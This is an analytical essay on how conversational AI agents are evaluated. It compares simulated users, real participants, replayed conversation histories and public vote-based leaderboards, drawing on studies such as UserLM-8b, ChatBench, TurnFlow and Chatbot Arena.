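Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found good evidence for this worry. They told assistant models to play users who write briefly, spread information over several messages and make the occasional typo. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the agent says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time. Otherwise it acted as an assistant and tried to answer its own question. It also hardly ever ended a conversation. Although GPT-4o is a more capable assistant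 than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it was not a better user, beating the smaller model on only two of six measures.

UserLM-8b is a model trained on the user's side of real conversations. Its training data was 384,336 English conversations from WildChat, with near-duplicates removed. GPT-4o summarised in general terms what each user wanted, and UserLM-8b learned to write the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far. It also learned when to stop, because each conversation ended with a marker for the user leaving. The summaries had to be vague, since a model given every detail just repeats them. The tester therefore sets the general aim, while the details, pace and ending come from patterns the model learned from real users.

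UserLM-8b stayed in the user role 94% of the time. A detector of machine-written text gave its messages an average 80% chance of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM-8b did better when its training started from a model that had not been trained as an assistant, which suggests that assistant training makes a model worse at simulating users.

Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 mathematics and programming tasks to GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower score as more realistic, but no people took part in this test, so it can't show which score is closer to what GPT-4o would get with real users. UserLM-8b also made some tasks harder. It often added requirements of its own, such as naming a function "rabbit" or avoiding certain built-in commands,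 which GPT-4o almost never did. UserLM-8b also left out more of the details that the task didn't strictly require. Real users do both, but perhaps not as often.

This freedom is a problem for an outcome check because each τ-bench task has only one correct ending. If a simulated customer decided to keep the thermostat after all, the answer key would be wrong. Zheng and colleagues count such departures from the goal as faults in a simulated user, whereas Naous and colleagues consider variety part of what makes their simulated user realistic. A tester who wants UserLM-8b's variety would need a judge that can account for new demands.

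UserLM-8b was trained on conversations between people and ChatGPT, and those people may not behave like customers returning a chair. Naous and colleagues hope others will train versions for particular groups of users, but note that suitable conversations are often hard to collect. They still recommend testing with real experts for specialised work such as law or science.

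## The case for real users

People who insist on testing with real users argue that an agent's success depends on what users omit, misread and ignore, and that nobody can write all of this into a simulated user's instructions. A real customer may leave out her order number because she assumes the shop can see it, type the number from last year's order, or skim past the agent's request for it. A simulated customer leaves the number out only if the instructions or the model's habits lead to that.

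*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) makes the general case for testing with real users. Most tests measure only the quality of a model's output, as judged by outsiders. Lee and colleagues also record how the user and the model arrived at the output, ask users what they thought, and treat preferences such as enjoyment separately from quality.

In one of their experiments, 342 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) took a multiple-choice quiz. One question asked how many people thought Nixon should be removed from office before he resigned. The model saw only what the participant typed. A participant could copy out the question, ask whether 79% was right, or type something like "Nixon approval rating after watergate", which is a different question. When participants had a model to help them, they asked it nothing 14% of the time.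 As the quiz went on, they wrote fewer full questions and included the answer choices more often.

The model that did worst on the nutrition questions by itself helped people most with them, although such reversals were a minority of the results. In a crossword experiment, participants found one model clearly the most helpful, but it improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles. Lee and colleagues suspect that its fluent, confident mistakes misled people. Current models are far better than these and would probably interpret vague queries better, but they still can't help with a question the user never asks.

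How people write to an agent can also depend on things outside the conversation. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly told 162 participants that their model was stronger than it was, weaker than it was, or about as strong as it was. One task was to invent funny phrases from sets of letters. Participants who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages, and their final phrases stayed closer to the model's wording. Those who expected a weak model worked with it more collaboratively. However, the quality of the finished work depended on the model, not on what people believed about it. A simulated user may therefore give the right success rate without copying every quirk of real users.

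### Who sets the goal and who judges

In the most common kind of study, the tester gives participants a task to act out. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) paid people on the recruitment site Prolific £1.20 for about eight minutes and told them to imagine being the person in a written scenario while they talked to a chatbot. The tester chooses the goal, and the result is judged by the participant or by an outcome check. This makes agents easy to compare, but participants have no reason of their own to care about the outcome. Some testers add an incentive. *ChatBench* (2025) tried out a bonus for correct answers, but this gave participants a reason to cheat by looking them up.

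A randomised trial adds a control group that does the task without the agent. Because chance decides who gets the agent, any large difference between the groups is probably due to the agent. Oxford researchers tested medical advice this way, and Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison within each person by withholding the model for half of a quiz. If people get 45% of questions right alone and 60% with help, the agent has added 15 percentage points, which the 60% score alone wouldn't show. Trials still leave out much of what people ask agents for, because the tester still chooses the goal and the task usually needs a correct answer to check the outcome against.

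Medical schools use trained actors, called simulated patients, or standardised patients when every actor must present a case the same way. A written case sets the complaint and symptoms, and an examiner usually judges the consultation. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, used transcripts of 21 such consultations to check programs that play patients. They chose actors because privacy rules make real consultations hard to get, and they acknowledge that actors are an imperfect standard. The actors gave short answers of about 13 words and hesitated often. But they had studied the case, whereas a real patient with a cough may not mention last month's trip because they don't know it matters. A test with people should catch that kind of omission. Actors are also expensive to recruit and train.

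On a public comparison site, users bring their own goals. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. A visitor writes a message, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Because the visitor chooses the goal and judges the answers, the tester has no independent check on success, and a false answer gets the vote if the visitor believes it.

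A company can also release the agent and observe how people use it. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) suggest measuring how long unpaid users talk to an agent and whether they come back. They warn that these users' goals may not match what the researchers want to know, and that other groups will find the test hard to repeat.

### Are participants simulating too?

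A participant given a card with the goal of returning a chair is also simulating a user. If every test uses some kind of simulated user, a simulation program has the advantage of being cheaper than a human participant.

Defenders of human testing can reply that the card sets only the goal, while the participants' reading, typing and patience are their own. In Lee and colleagues' quiz, for example, people didn't have to pretend not to know the answers. This reply is weaker when participants have to act out feelings. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, used conversations in which people played an assigned emotion and situation for a chatbot designed to show empathy. Someone pretending to be upset may be much easier to comfort than someone who really is.

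In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) compared two sets of calls to Pittsburgh's telephone system for bus times. The public made 200 of the calls, and 39 people recruited to call from a laboratory with assigned trips made the other 102. The recruits completed 80.7% of their tasks and the public 67%. Recruits talked more and kept going for longer. Real callers interrupted, asked for help and pressed telephone keys more often. They usually began with a route number, since many already knew their bus and wanted only the time, whereas recruits often began with a place. In 20% of the real calls, the system's first recording of the caller contained only background noise, compared with 2% of the laboratory calls.

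Testing without real users can change how systems rank as well as overstate a success rate by 14 points, so it can mislead even a tester who only wants to know which system is better. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011) reports such a change. Speech researchers first tested several bus information systems on assigned trips, and then three of the systems took real calls. The best system in the first test succeeded on 89.4% of calls, but on only 64.6% with the public. A slower system that asked for one piece of information at a time fell from 74.6% to 71.9%, which was the highest rate with the public. Both gaps between these two systems were about two and a half times their standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so chance is unlikely to explain the change of order.

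Black and colleagues trace much of the change to speech recognition. With real callers, the share of words that the first system got wrong rose from 28% to 43%, while the slower system's share rose from 28% to only 36%, perhaps because its narrow questions drew simpler answers. Some calls counted as failures may have ended because the caller's bus had arrived. Street noise doesn't affect a typed chat, so I wouldn't expect gaps of the same size in tests of written agents today. But someone paid to finish a task still has a reason to put up with an agent that a customer would abandon.

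### Who is missing

Recruits who choose their own topics have less acting to do, but researchers still screen them. Morabito and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers in the United States who had completed more than 100 studies on Prolific, with an approval rate of at least 98%. Svikhnushina and Pu required the people who rated their conversations to have 10,000 approved tasks on Amazon's crowdwork site. Such rules keep out bots and careless workers, but they also exclude anyone new to online studies. The pools probably contain few people who struggle with computers or are too ill or busy to do surveys for money. A health service or benefits office may care about those people most.

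Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, sought a more representative mix of users by recruiting 23,404 people from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. They let participants talk about whatever they liked with two models side by side, and weighted the results to match census figures. Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank among the 28 tested differed by 2.8 places between an age group and the whole sample, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. One Mistral model came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those 55 and over.

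Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which sells access to participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. Weighting can correct the share of older people in a sample, but it can't correct for differences between older people who join Prolific and those who never would. The study also used a language model to warn participants who sent one-word messages, as many real users do, or who seemed not to be trying, and it removed those with three warnings. Fewer than 1.6% were removed, but the warnings may have changed how the others wrote.

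### Rating a reply, a conversation or a pair

A tester who has people talk to the agents must also decide what they should rate. Smith and colleagues compared the main options using versions of BlenderBot, a chat model from Facebook. Participants could mark each reply as good or bad while they talked, or score the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. They could also choose between replies from two models at every turn, and the conversation continued with the chosen reply. Other people read two finished conversations and said which agent they would rather talk to.

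The researchers expected the full BlenderBot to beat three altered versions, so they took a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. These are its win rates when the question was which agent people preferred:

| Rating format | Against a version with shorter replies | Against a smaller model | Against a version without conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
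| Compare two whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Rate each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate the whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No format was best in every case. People choosing between two replies in the middle of a conversation easily noticed replies that made no sense, while differences in length stood out when people saw two agents side by side. A fifth format, in which people compared conversations that each model had held with itself, gave 82%, 55% and 66%, close to the results for conversations with people.

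The 93% is partly due to Smith and colleagues counting a whole conversation as a win for whichever model won more of its turns. When they counted turns individually, the figure was 82%, which is still the highest in its column. The results for length are harder to interpret, because a high win rate could have either of two explanations. Comparing agents side by side may make people better at noticing a real improvement, or it may just make them favour the longer text.

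Scores for a whole conversation also followed the later replies more closely than the early ones, so they may give too little weight to a bad start. Scores for single agents varied with the day they were collected, so Smith and colleagues had to test all the models at the same time.

Newer evidence from Arena shows that such absolute judgements can drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For 14 pairs that appeared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase for every pair. The same voters became harsher over time, probably because better models had raised their standards. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. A tester comparing this year's agent with last year's should therefore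 have people judge both together, although the comparison alone can't show whether either agent is good enough to release.

Live comparisons can also have some of the awkwardness of replay, because one message may have to fit two different conversations. Petrova and colleagues sent each of the participant's messages to both models, since separate conversations might have drifted onto different subjects. But if one agent asks which item the customer wants to return and the other asks where to send the refund, a single message has to answer both.

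It also matters whether the judge took part in the conversation. Svikhnushina and Pu had outsiders read and score 1,920 finished conversations. For individual conversations, the outsiders' scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the participants' own, while scores from GPT-4, given detailed instructions, had a correlation of 0.58. People are evidently poor at judging from a transcript how a conversation felt to those in it, at least when the subject is emotional.

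### What public votes reward

Public sites turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent the rating that best fits its wins and losses. On the usual scale, the chance that agent A beats agent B is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is A's rating minus B's. If A leads by 100 points, it should win 64% of the votes between them.

These ratings come from a self-selected group. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the people in Arena's data chose first to use the site and then to vote. Most voters also have only a brief conversation before voting. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, and found that 88.7% came after a single user message.

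Presentation seems to matter too. Answers with more bold text and more varied vocabulary won more often, even after allowing for length, other formatting and which model wrote them. A typical difference in the amount of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into about 53 to 47. In conversations with more than one user message, the increase was only 3%. This doesn't prove that longer conversations make voters less influenced by bold text, because people who continue a conversation may differ from those who don't.

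Sites can adjust for this by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, and according to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena has done so by default since May 2025. On the French site in July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that adjusting for formatting made the ranking a better guide to ability. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of test results, and the adjusted one 0.70. Clear formatting may be part of a good answer. An experiment that changed the formatting but kept the content the same could settle this.

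Morabito and colleagues found that after people used a model, their opinion of it changed depending on whether it had met their expectations. How well they had done on the tasks made no measurable difference. The paper applies this finding to public leaderboards, which I think goes too far, because Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. The finding applies better to customers who rate an agent after reading the company's advertising.

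Companies can also exploit how a leaderboard works. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best. Even if ten versions are equally good, one will score highest by luck, so publishing only that score inflates the model's rating. Small advantages like this can matter at the top of the leaderboard, where *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the ranking.

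## Does a fixed history change the verdict?

An agent's score depends on the histories it has to continue. Final-turn scoring uses histories that the recorded agent helped to produce, while an interactive test uses those that the tested agent produces itself. Let *s*(*h*) be the tested agent's average score for its next reply after history *h*. Then

static score = Σ *D*<sub>old</sub>(*h*) × *s*(*h*)

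interactive score = Σ *D*<sub>new</sub>(*h*) × *s*(*h*)

Here *D*<sub>old</sub>(*h*) is the share of the recorded agent's conversations that have history *h*, *D*<sub>new</sub>(*h*) is the same share for the tested agent, and each sum runs over all histories.

Suppose the shop's old agent offered to refund the credit card in two-thirds of its conversations and asked the customer to choose between her credit card and her gift card in the other third. The new agent asks in two-thirds and offers in one-third. It completes 90% of returns correctly after an offer but 60% after a question, because customers answer the question in more varied ways. It scores (2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 60%) = 80% on the old histories, but would score 70% in its own conversations. The static test measures the new agent's accuracy correctly in each situation but gives too much weight to the easier one.

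### Reweighting the old conversations

If the old conversations are only in the wrong proportions, a tester can try to correct this by giving each conversation the weight *w*(*h*) = *D*<sub>new</sub>(*h*) / *D*<sub>old</sub>(*h*). In the example, conversations with an offer get a weight of 1/2, those with a question get a weight of 2, and the weighted score is 70%.

The tester can calculate these weights without knowing how users behave. The probability of a history is the product of one factor for each agent reply and one for each user message. After the same history, the same users would write the same things to either agent, so their factors cancel. For each turn, this leaves the probability that the new agent would give the recorded reply, divided by the probability that the old agent would. Multiplying these ratios over all the turns gives *w*(*h*). This method is called *importance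 weighting*, and using records of one decision-maker to estimate how another would do is called *off-policy evaluation*.

In long conversations, multiplying the ratios gives a few recordings most of the weight. When the weights average 1, *n* weighted conversations are roughly as informative as *n* / E[*w*²] ordinary ones, where E[*w*²] is the average squared weight. In the example it is (2/3 × 1/4) + (1/3 × 4) = 1.5. If a conversation has eight independent turns like this one, the average squared weight becomes 1.5⁸, or about 26, and a thousand recordings are as informative as about 39 ordinary conversations. With twenty turns it exceeds 3,300, and the thousand recordings are less informative than one ordinary conversation.

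This is harder with real agents, because they write whole sentences instead of choosing between two replies. Two language models can give the same sentence very different probabilities. A tester can group replies by what they do, such as offering or asking, but then has to assume that users don't react to the wording. If the old agent never mentioned the gift card, the tester has no recording to give more weight to. Weights can't repair replay either, because replay produces mismatched questions and answers that would hardly ever occur in a live conversation with either agent.

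In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) present ENIGMA, a method that trains a model to estimate the weights directly instead of multiplying one ratio per turn. It uses existing conversations between people and other agents, and needs neither a simulated user nor those agents' probabilities. Its estimates correlated better with human ratings than earlier automatic measures did. But the existing conversations still have to include behavior similar to the new agent's, because training a model can't make up for missing evidence.

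### The same cases under four methods

For TurnFlow, Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of weights by running the same 200 cases in several ways. The agents passed 32.5% of cases with final-turn scoring, 35.0% with replay, 36.5% with a simulated user who reacted to them, and 43.5% with scripted disclosure, in which templates deliver each fact at a set turn. The difference between final-turn scoring and the simulated user is only eight cases, which could easily be chance. Scripted disclosure's seven-point lead over the simulated user is more suggestive of a real difference, and Chen and colleagues attribute it to the templates stating facts more plainly.

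These averages might suggest that replay is nearly as good as a live conversation. Chen and colleagues then took scenarios that one model had passed live and another had failed. They gave each model either the user messages from the other's conversation or that whole conversation up to the last reply. As a control, they also had models reuse their own earlier conversations.

| What the model received | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Verdicts that changed when it reused its own conversation |
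|---|---|---|---|
| User messages only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Whole history | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0% |

One TurnFlow scenario suggests how this happens. A man who runs a gym alone wants to build a simple booking page over a weekend, then asks to add payments, subscriptions and analytics. A Kimi model replied that this was "a full subscription billing platform, not a simple project", and passed. An OpenAI model responded favorably to each addition, eventually described a basic version as realistic for one weekend, and failed. If the OpenAI model had to continue Kimi's conversation, Kimi's warning would appear to be one of its own earlier replies, and it could pass just by staying consistent with that warning.

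Verdicts changed in both directions, so the changes largely cancel in an average. All four percentages for borrowed conversations are consistent with 48 pairs of models in each direction, or 96 verdicts in total. If that is the number, borrowed user messages turned 22 failures into passes and 26 passes into failures, changing half of the verdicts but lowering the overall pass rate by only four points. This might not matter to a developer who wants only a pass rate, but one who reads the failed conversations to decide what to fix would often be reading the wrong ones.

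### Pairs chosen because they disagreed

Chen and colleagues chose pairs whose live verdicts differed, which may exaggerate the effect because some models fail a scenario by bad luck and would pass on a second try. If two identical models each pass every scenario half the time, then whenever one passes and the other fails, the failing model would pass a fresh live conversation half the time, even without any borrowing.

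The inflation is smaller if most disagreements are genuine. Suppose model A always passes and model B always fails in 20 scenarios, and each passes half the time in another 20. A passes and B fails in all of the first 20 and, on average, five of the others, for a total of 25. If B tries those 25 again in new live conversations, it will pass 2.5 on average, or 10%. If B passed 46% with borrowed conversations, most of that rate would then be due to the borrowing.

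Chance variation in a model's replies can't explain much of the effect, because only 3.6% of verdicts changed when models reused their own user messages and wrote all their replies again. Inconsistent judging is also an unlikely cause, because Chen and colleagues had the judge score the same replies 15 times and dropped any scenario on which a verdict changed. However, these controls kept the user messages fixed, and the simulated user would write different ones in a new live conversation. A fresh live run of the same pairs would have measured how often that changes the verdict. Even if it had changed 20% of verdicts, borrowing would still account for roughly another 25 to 43 percentage points. The effect of borrowing is probably real but smaller than the table suggests.

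It also applies only where models disagree. If two models disagree on a quarter of scenarios, and borrowing changes no verdicts on the rest, between 11% and 16% of all verdicts change.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the back-and-forth. They took 320 cases that models had consistently failed and put all the user's facts and the final question into one message. Half of the cases now passed, and the consistency of the earlier failures makes luck a less likely explanation. About 80% passed in scenarios where the model has to track changing facts or satisfy several constraints at once.

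For "goal shift" scenarios it was one case in 64. In these, the user first asks whether a plan makes sense and later wants help carrying it out, although the doubts about it remain unresolved. Of 22 goal-shift cases that models had consistently passed in conversation, only three still passed as a single message. In one that passed in conversation, the model reminded the user that they had "just identified" serious problems with his plan. The model's own earlier replies, which the single-message version leaves out, may have helped it do so.

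### Changing only the agent's earlier replies

Using a borrowed conversation can change both the user's messages and the agent's apparent earlier replies. Two studies kept the user's messages fixed and changed only the agent's earlier replies.

*RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models play characters such as celebrities, fictional people and invented personalities. Each conversation has more than 20 user messages, all written in advance, and the tested model normally writes every reply. For comparison, the researchers filled the history with replies from ChatGPT-4o and scored only the tested model's next reply. This raised the scores of five models by an average of about 4 points out of 100.

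The models also became harder to tell apart. The gap between the best and worst of the five shrank from 12.3 points to 7.4 in English and from 15.7 to 8.6 in Chinese. The good replies in the history served as examples to copy. Qwen2.5-72B's score for expressing emotion in English rose from 68 to 84. Xiang and colleagues say that small models benefited most, but the biggest overall gain in English, 8.1 points, was for Qwen2.5-72B, a fairly large model, which moved ahead of Llama-3.1-8B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already the best of the five, gained 2 points in English and less than 1 in Chinese. Testers who take histories from a strong agent are therefore likely to inflate the scores of weak ones.

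*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* describes the opposite change, removing the agent's earlier replies. A simulated user gave five models tasks such as mathematics problems and database queries, revealing the details over several turns. The researchers then replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

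Individual results changed much more than the overall success rate. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. That changed 26% of verdicts, but the success rate only rose from 69% to 75%. Some of those changes must be luck, since the models wrote new last replies. To check, the researchers had one model, Qwen3-14B, rewrite its last reply in 40 conversations that had gone badly, with the history unchanged. Blanking the earlier replies gave scores 0.36 higher than rewriting alone, so luck wasn't the main cause in those conversations.

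The effect of blanking also depended on the kind of task. It raised scores by 0.22 on tasks where the model has to call software functions, but lowered them by 0.13 on programming tasks, perhaps because a model can build on its earlier drafts of a program.

The researchers also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task given in a single message. In 64% of them, blanking at least one of the replies raised the final score. Most replies made no difference, and those near the end mattered no more than earlier ones. A tester therefore can't make a borrowed history safe to use just by letting the new agent write the last few replies.

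This part of the study also gives some idea of how much selection can inflate an effect. Blanking one reply raised scores by an average of 0.15 over the original, disappointing results. In the smaller Qwen3-14B group, the researchers instead compared blanking with new runs that kept the reply, and the gain was 0.08. Because the groups differ, the gap between the two gains isn't a clean measure of the inflation, but its direction is what we would expect if some of the original failures were bad luck.

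### Letting the user react

Researchers noticed the problem before today's language models. Many tested booking systems on MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 conversations between people about restaurants, hotels, taxis and similar services. They usually replayed the recorded conversations to the system. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, give an example where the system asks where a taxi should pick the user up, and the recorded user replies "I want to arrive by 12:45."

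Cheng and colleagues trained a simulated user on the same collection and ran three systems both ways:

| System | Success with replay | Success with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% |
| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% |

All three systems did better when the user could react, and UBAR overtook MTTOD by only one point. Cheng and colleagues take the change of order as a sign that the systems hardly differ. The gains of 6 to 9 points are harder to dismiss, but they don't show that the higher rates are the accurate ones. The simulated user had learned from the same conversations as the systems, so its requests were probably worded like those in their training data. A program that rated how well consecutive messages fit together scored the simulated conversations (97%) above both the original conversations between people (93%) and the replayed ones (83%).

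*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison with real people, for systems that answer a series of questions about a text. The standard test filled the history with the correct answers instead of the system's own. When people questioned the systems and judged the answers, the systems ranked differently. Putting each system's own answers into the history doesn't solve this, because a recorded question may then stop making sense. "When did she leave the band?" is unclear if the system never mentioned the singer. The researchers rewrote such questions to name the person or thing they meant, and the automatic results then agreed better with people's judgements.

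A recent comparison tests agents that give advice through smart glasses. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractiveWorld*, built a simulated home in which a model watches through a person's eyes and tells them what to do. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays the person and follows the advice. The agent passes if everything ends up in the right place and state. There are 120 tasks, 20 of each kind. For the static version, the researchers stopped a recording just before the agent had to speak and asked one question about it, such as where a missing bottle was. These are the average pass rates of the eight models that took both tests:

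| Kind of task | Question about a recording | Whole task, live |
|---|---|---|
| Making a choice | 65% | 61% |
| Warning of a mistake | 68% | 28% |
| Helping a blind user | 53% | 31% |
| Planning | 48% | 19% |
| Finding an object | 47% | 26% |
| Step-by-step guidance | 44% | 13% |

The order of the models changed less than their scores. The rank correlation between the overall results live and on the recordings is 0.78, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first in both. But Claude Opus 5 came second live and fifth on the recordings.

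Much of the gap in pass rates has causes other than the fixed histories. In the static guidance tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right next instruction 60% of the time, but it completed only 10% of the live tasks. If a live task needs five correct instructions and each has an independent 60% chance, the agent will complete about 8% of tasks even if it handles every history equally well. In the static warning tasks, the agent is asked whether the user should be stopped, whereas the live agent has to notice the danger unprompted. The recordings also put agents at a disadvantage, because an agent watching one can't ask the person to turn a package round and show the label, as a live agent can. Wang and colleagues found many tasks that models passed only live and many that they passed only on the recording. Their comparison is good evidence that answering one question doesn't measure the ability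 to complete a task, but it provides little evidence about whose history the agent should continue.

### When a fixed history is harmless

In the refund example, the static score was wrong because the two agents led customers into different situations and the new agent did better in one than the other. If either of these isn't true, the static and interactive scores are the same.

Two agents are likely to create similar situations if one is a small update of the other, or if users have little reason to react, as with a prepared list of questions about a picture. Even then, it is better to let the tested agent write its own earlier replies, because preset replies changed scores in RMTBench even though the user's messages stayed the same.

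An agent will do about equally well after different histories if the user's latest message can stand alone, for example when the user changes the subject. By the measure used in *MultiTurnRoute*, 41% of messages in WildChat and 46% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, both public collections, depend little on the earlier conversation. The choice of history may also matter little for some of the other messages, if they depend on what the user said earlier and not on what the agent said.

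Sometimes the fixed history is what the tester wants to study, as when Anthropic tested whether its models would correct course after earlier flattery.

Excluding InteractiveWorld, where the task itself changed, fixing part of the conversation moved average scores by up to about 9 points in these experiments. So an agent that leads by 30 points in a static test is probably better in live conversations too, but a lead of 3 points could easily disappear. The riskiest cases are long tasks in which early choices limit what can happen later, as when an agent files a customer's only permitted exchange before asking about her other items.

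### Settling a doubtful case

A tester who doubts a ranking of agents A and B from old recordings can check it inexpensively. The tester collects live conversations with both agents, then scores both agents' final replies on A's histories and again on B's. If A wins on both sets, the choice of recordings probably didn't decide the ranking. If each agent wins on its own histories, or both do better on A's, the tester needs full live conversations to compare them.

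To find out how many individual verdicts a borrowed history changes, the tester could repeat the TurnFlow experiment with the missing control. One live run of each agent would be used only to pick the scenarios where their verdicts differ. On those scenarios, each agent would then get both a new live conversation and the other agent's old one. The new live conversations would show how many verdicts change by chance, and any further changes with the borrowed ones would be due to the history. If the true rates of change were 20% with new conversations and 45% with borrowed ones, about 50 pairs under each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At TurnFlow's cost of about five cents a conversation, running both agents on 200 scenarios and then adding 100 conversations would cost about $25, not counting the judging.

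If a program plays the user in the live conversations, this experiment can show that the history matters, but not which score is closer to what customers would experience. Learning which score is closer requires people to play the user.

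## Do tests without people predict what people achieve?

Two studies tested the same models on the same tasks with and without people playing the user. In one of the tests without people, the model received the whole task in a single message, which is the simplest kind of static test. In the other, a simulated user presented the task in conversation.

### Exam questions as conversations

*ChatBench* uses 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement, all from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions. In the main study, 650 paid participants each answered three questions alone and nine more with the help of GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. About half had to try each of the nine alone first, and the rest went straight to the model. The researchers blocked copying and pasting, so participants had to type the question in some form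 themselves. The main study and two pilots together produced 7,336 conversations.

They also tested each model alone, in two ways. For the letter-only score, the model had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require. For the free-text score, it received the question and the options and replied however it liked, and GPT-4o picked out the answer. These are the results, with those of the participants who went straight to the model in the last column:

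| Subject | Model | Letter only | Free text | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 74% | 99% | 78% | 92% |
| Elementary maths | Llama | 43% | 88% | 81% | 86% |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 49% | 85% | 41% | 70% |
| High school maths | Llama | 30% | 64% | 45% | 62% |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 44% | 73% | 28% | 52% |
| College maths | Llama | 30% | 41% | 40% | 46% |
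| Physics | GPT-4o | 96% | 97% | 55% | 84% |
| Physics | Llama | 57% | 62% | 46% | 67% |
| Moral judgement | GPT-4o | 80% | 72% | 73% | 79% |
| Moral judgement | Llama | 31% | 49% | 79% | 72% |

On average, the letter-only score differed from accuracy with people by 21 points, and the free-text score differed by 10. A model that has to reply with one letter can't write out its working, which probably explains most of Llama's jump from 43% to 88% in elementary maths.

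Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o's accuracy with people was about 10 points below its free-text score, and Llama's was about 6 points above. GPT-4o's lead therefore shrank from 25 points to 9, or to 5 among participants who had tried each question first. GPT-4o still led in every subject in the table, so a company could have used the free-text scores to pick the more accurate model. But if it had used them to decide whether to pay for the larger model, it would have greatly overestimated what its customers would gain.

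The free-text score also predicted poorly which questions people would get wrong. Its correlation with people's accuracy on individual questions was about 0.45, but would have been at least 0.88 if the two had differed only by chance.

### How people spoil right answers and rescue wrong ones

Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark. In these, the participant's first real message was close to the original question, the model answered it, and the participant submitted that answer. The share would probably have been higher if participants had been able to paste in the question.

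To see how people introduced errors, the researchers looked at questions that a model had answered correctly all 50 times on its own, but that a participant using it got wrong. Across more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36%, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. Often the participant had asked a related but different question, or left out something the model needed.

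One exam question asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not round to 500 to the nearest hundred. If a participant types "what numbers round to 500?", the model can correctly reply "450 to 549", but the participant still has to compare the four options with that range. In the benchmark, the model would have been given the options and made the comparison itself.

Participants using a model also correctly answered some questions that the model alone had got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had given the right answer, sometimes only after the participant pressed it. In the others, the participant chose correctly without a right answer from the model, though with four options some of these must have been lucky guesses.

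Overall, the models helped more than they hurt. Participants who tried a question first and then asked the model corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who gets 55 of 100 questions right alone would get about 74 right with the model.

Skill at using a model is partly separate from skill at answering the questions alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the ChatBench data and estimated a correlation of only 0.34 between the two. Participants whose messages took account of what the model knew and needed to be told did better with it, but no better alone. Thinking about the model's knowledge may not have caused the better results, since a clear message helps whatever the person was thinking. The findings still suggest that a simulated user should vary in how well it uses the agent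 as well as in what it knows.

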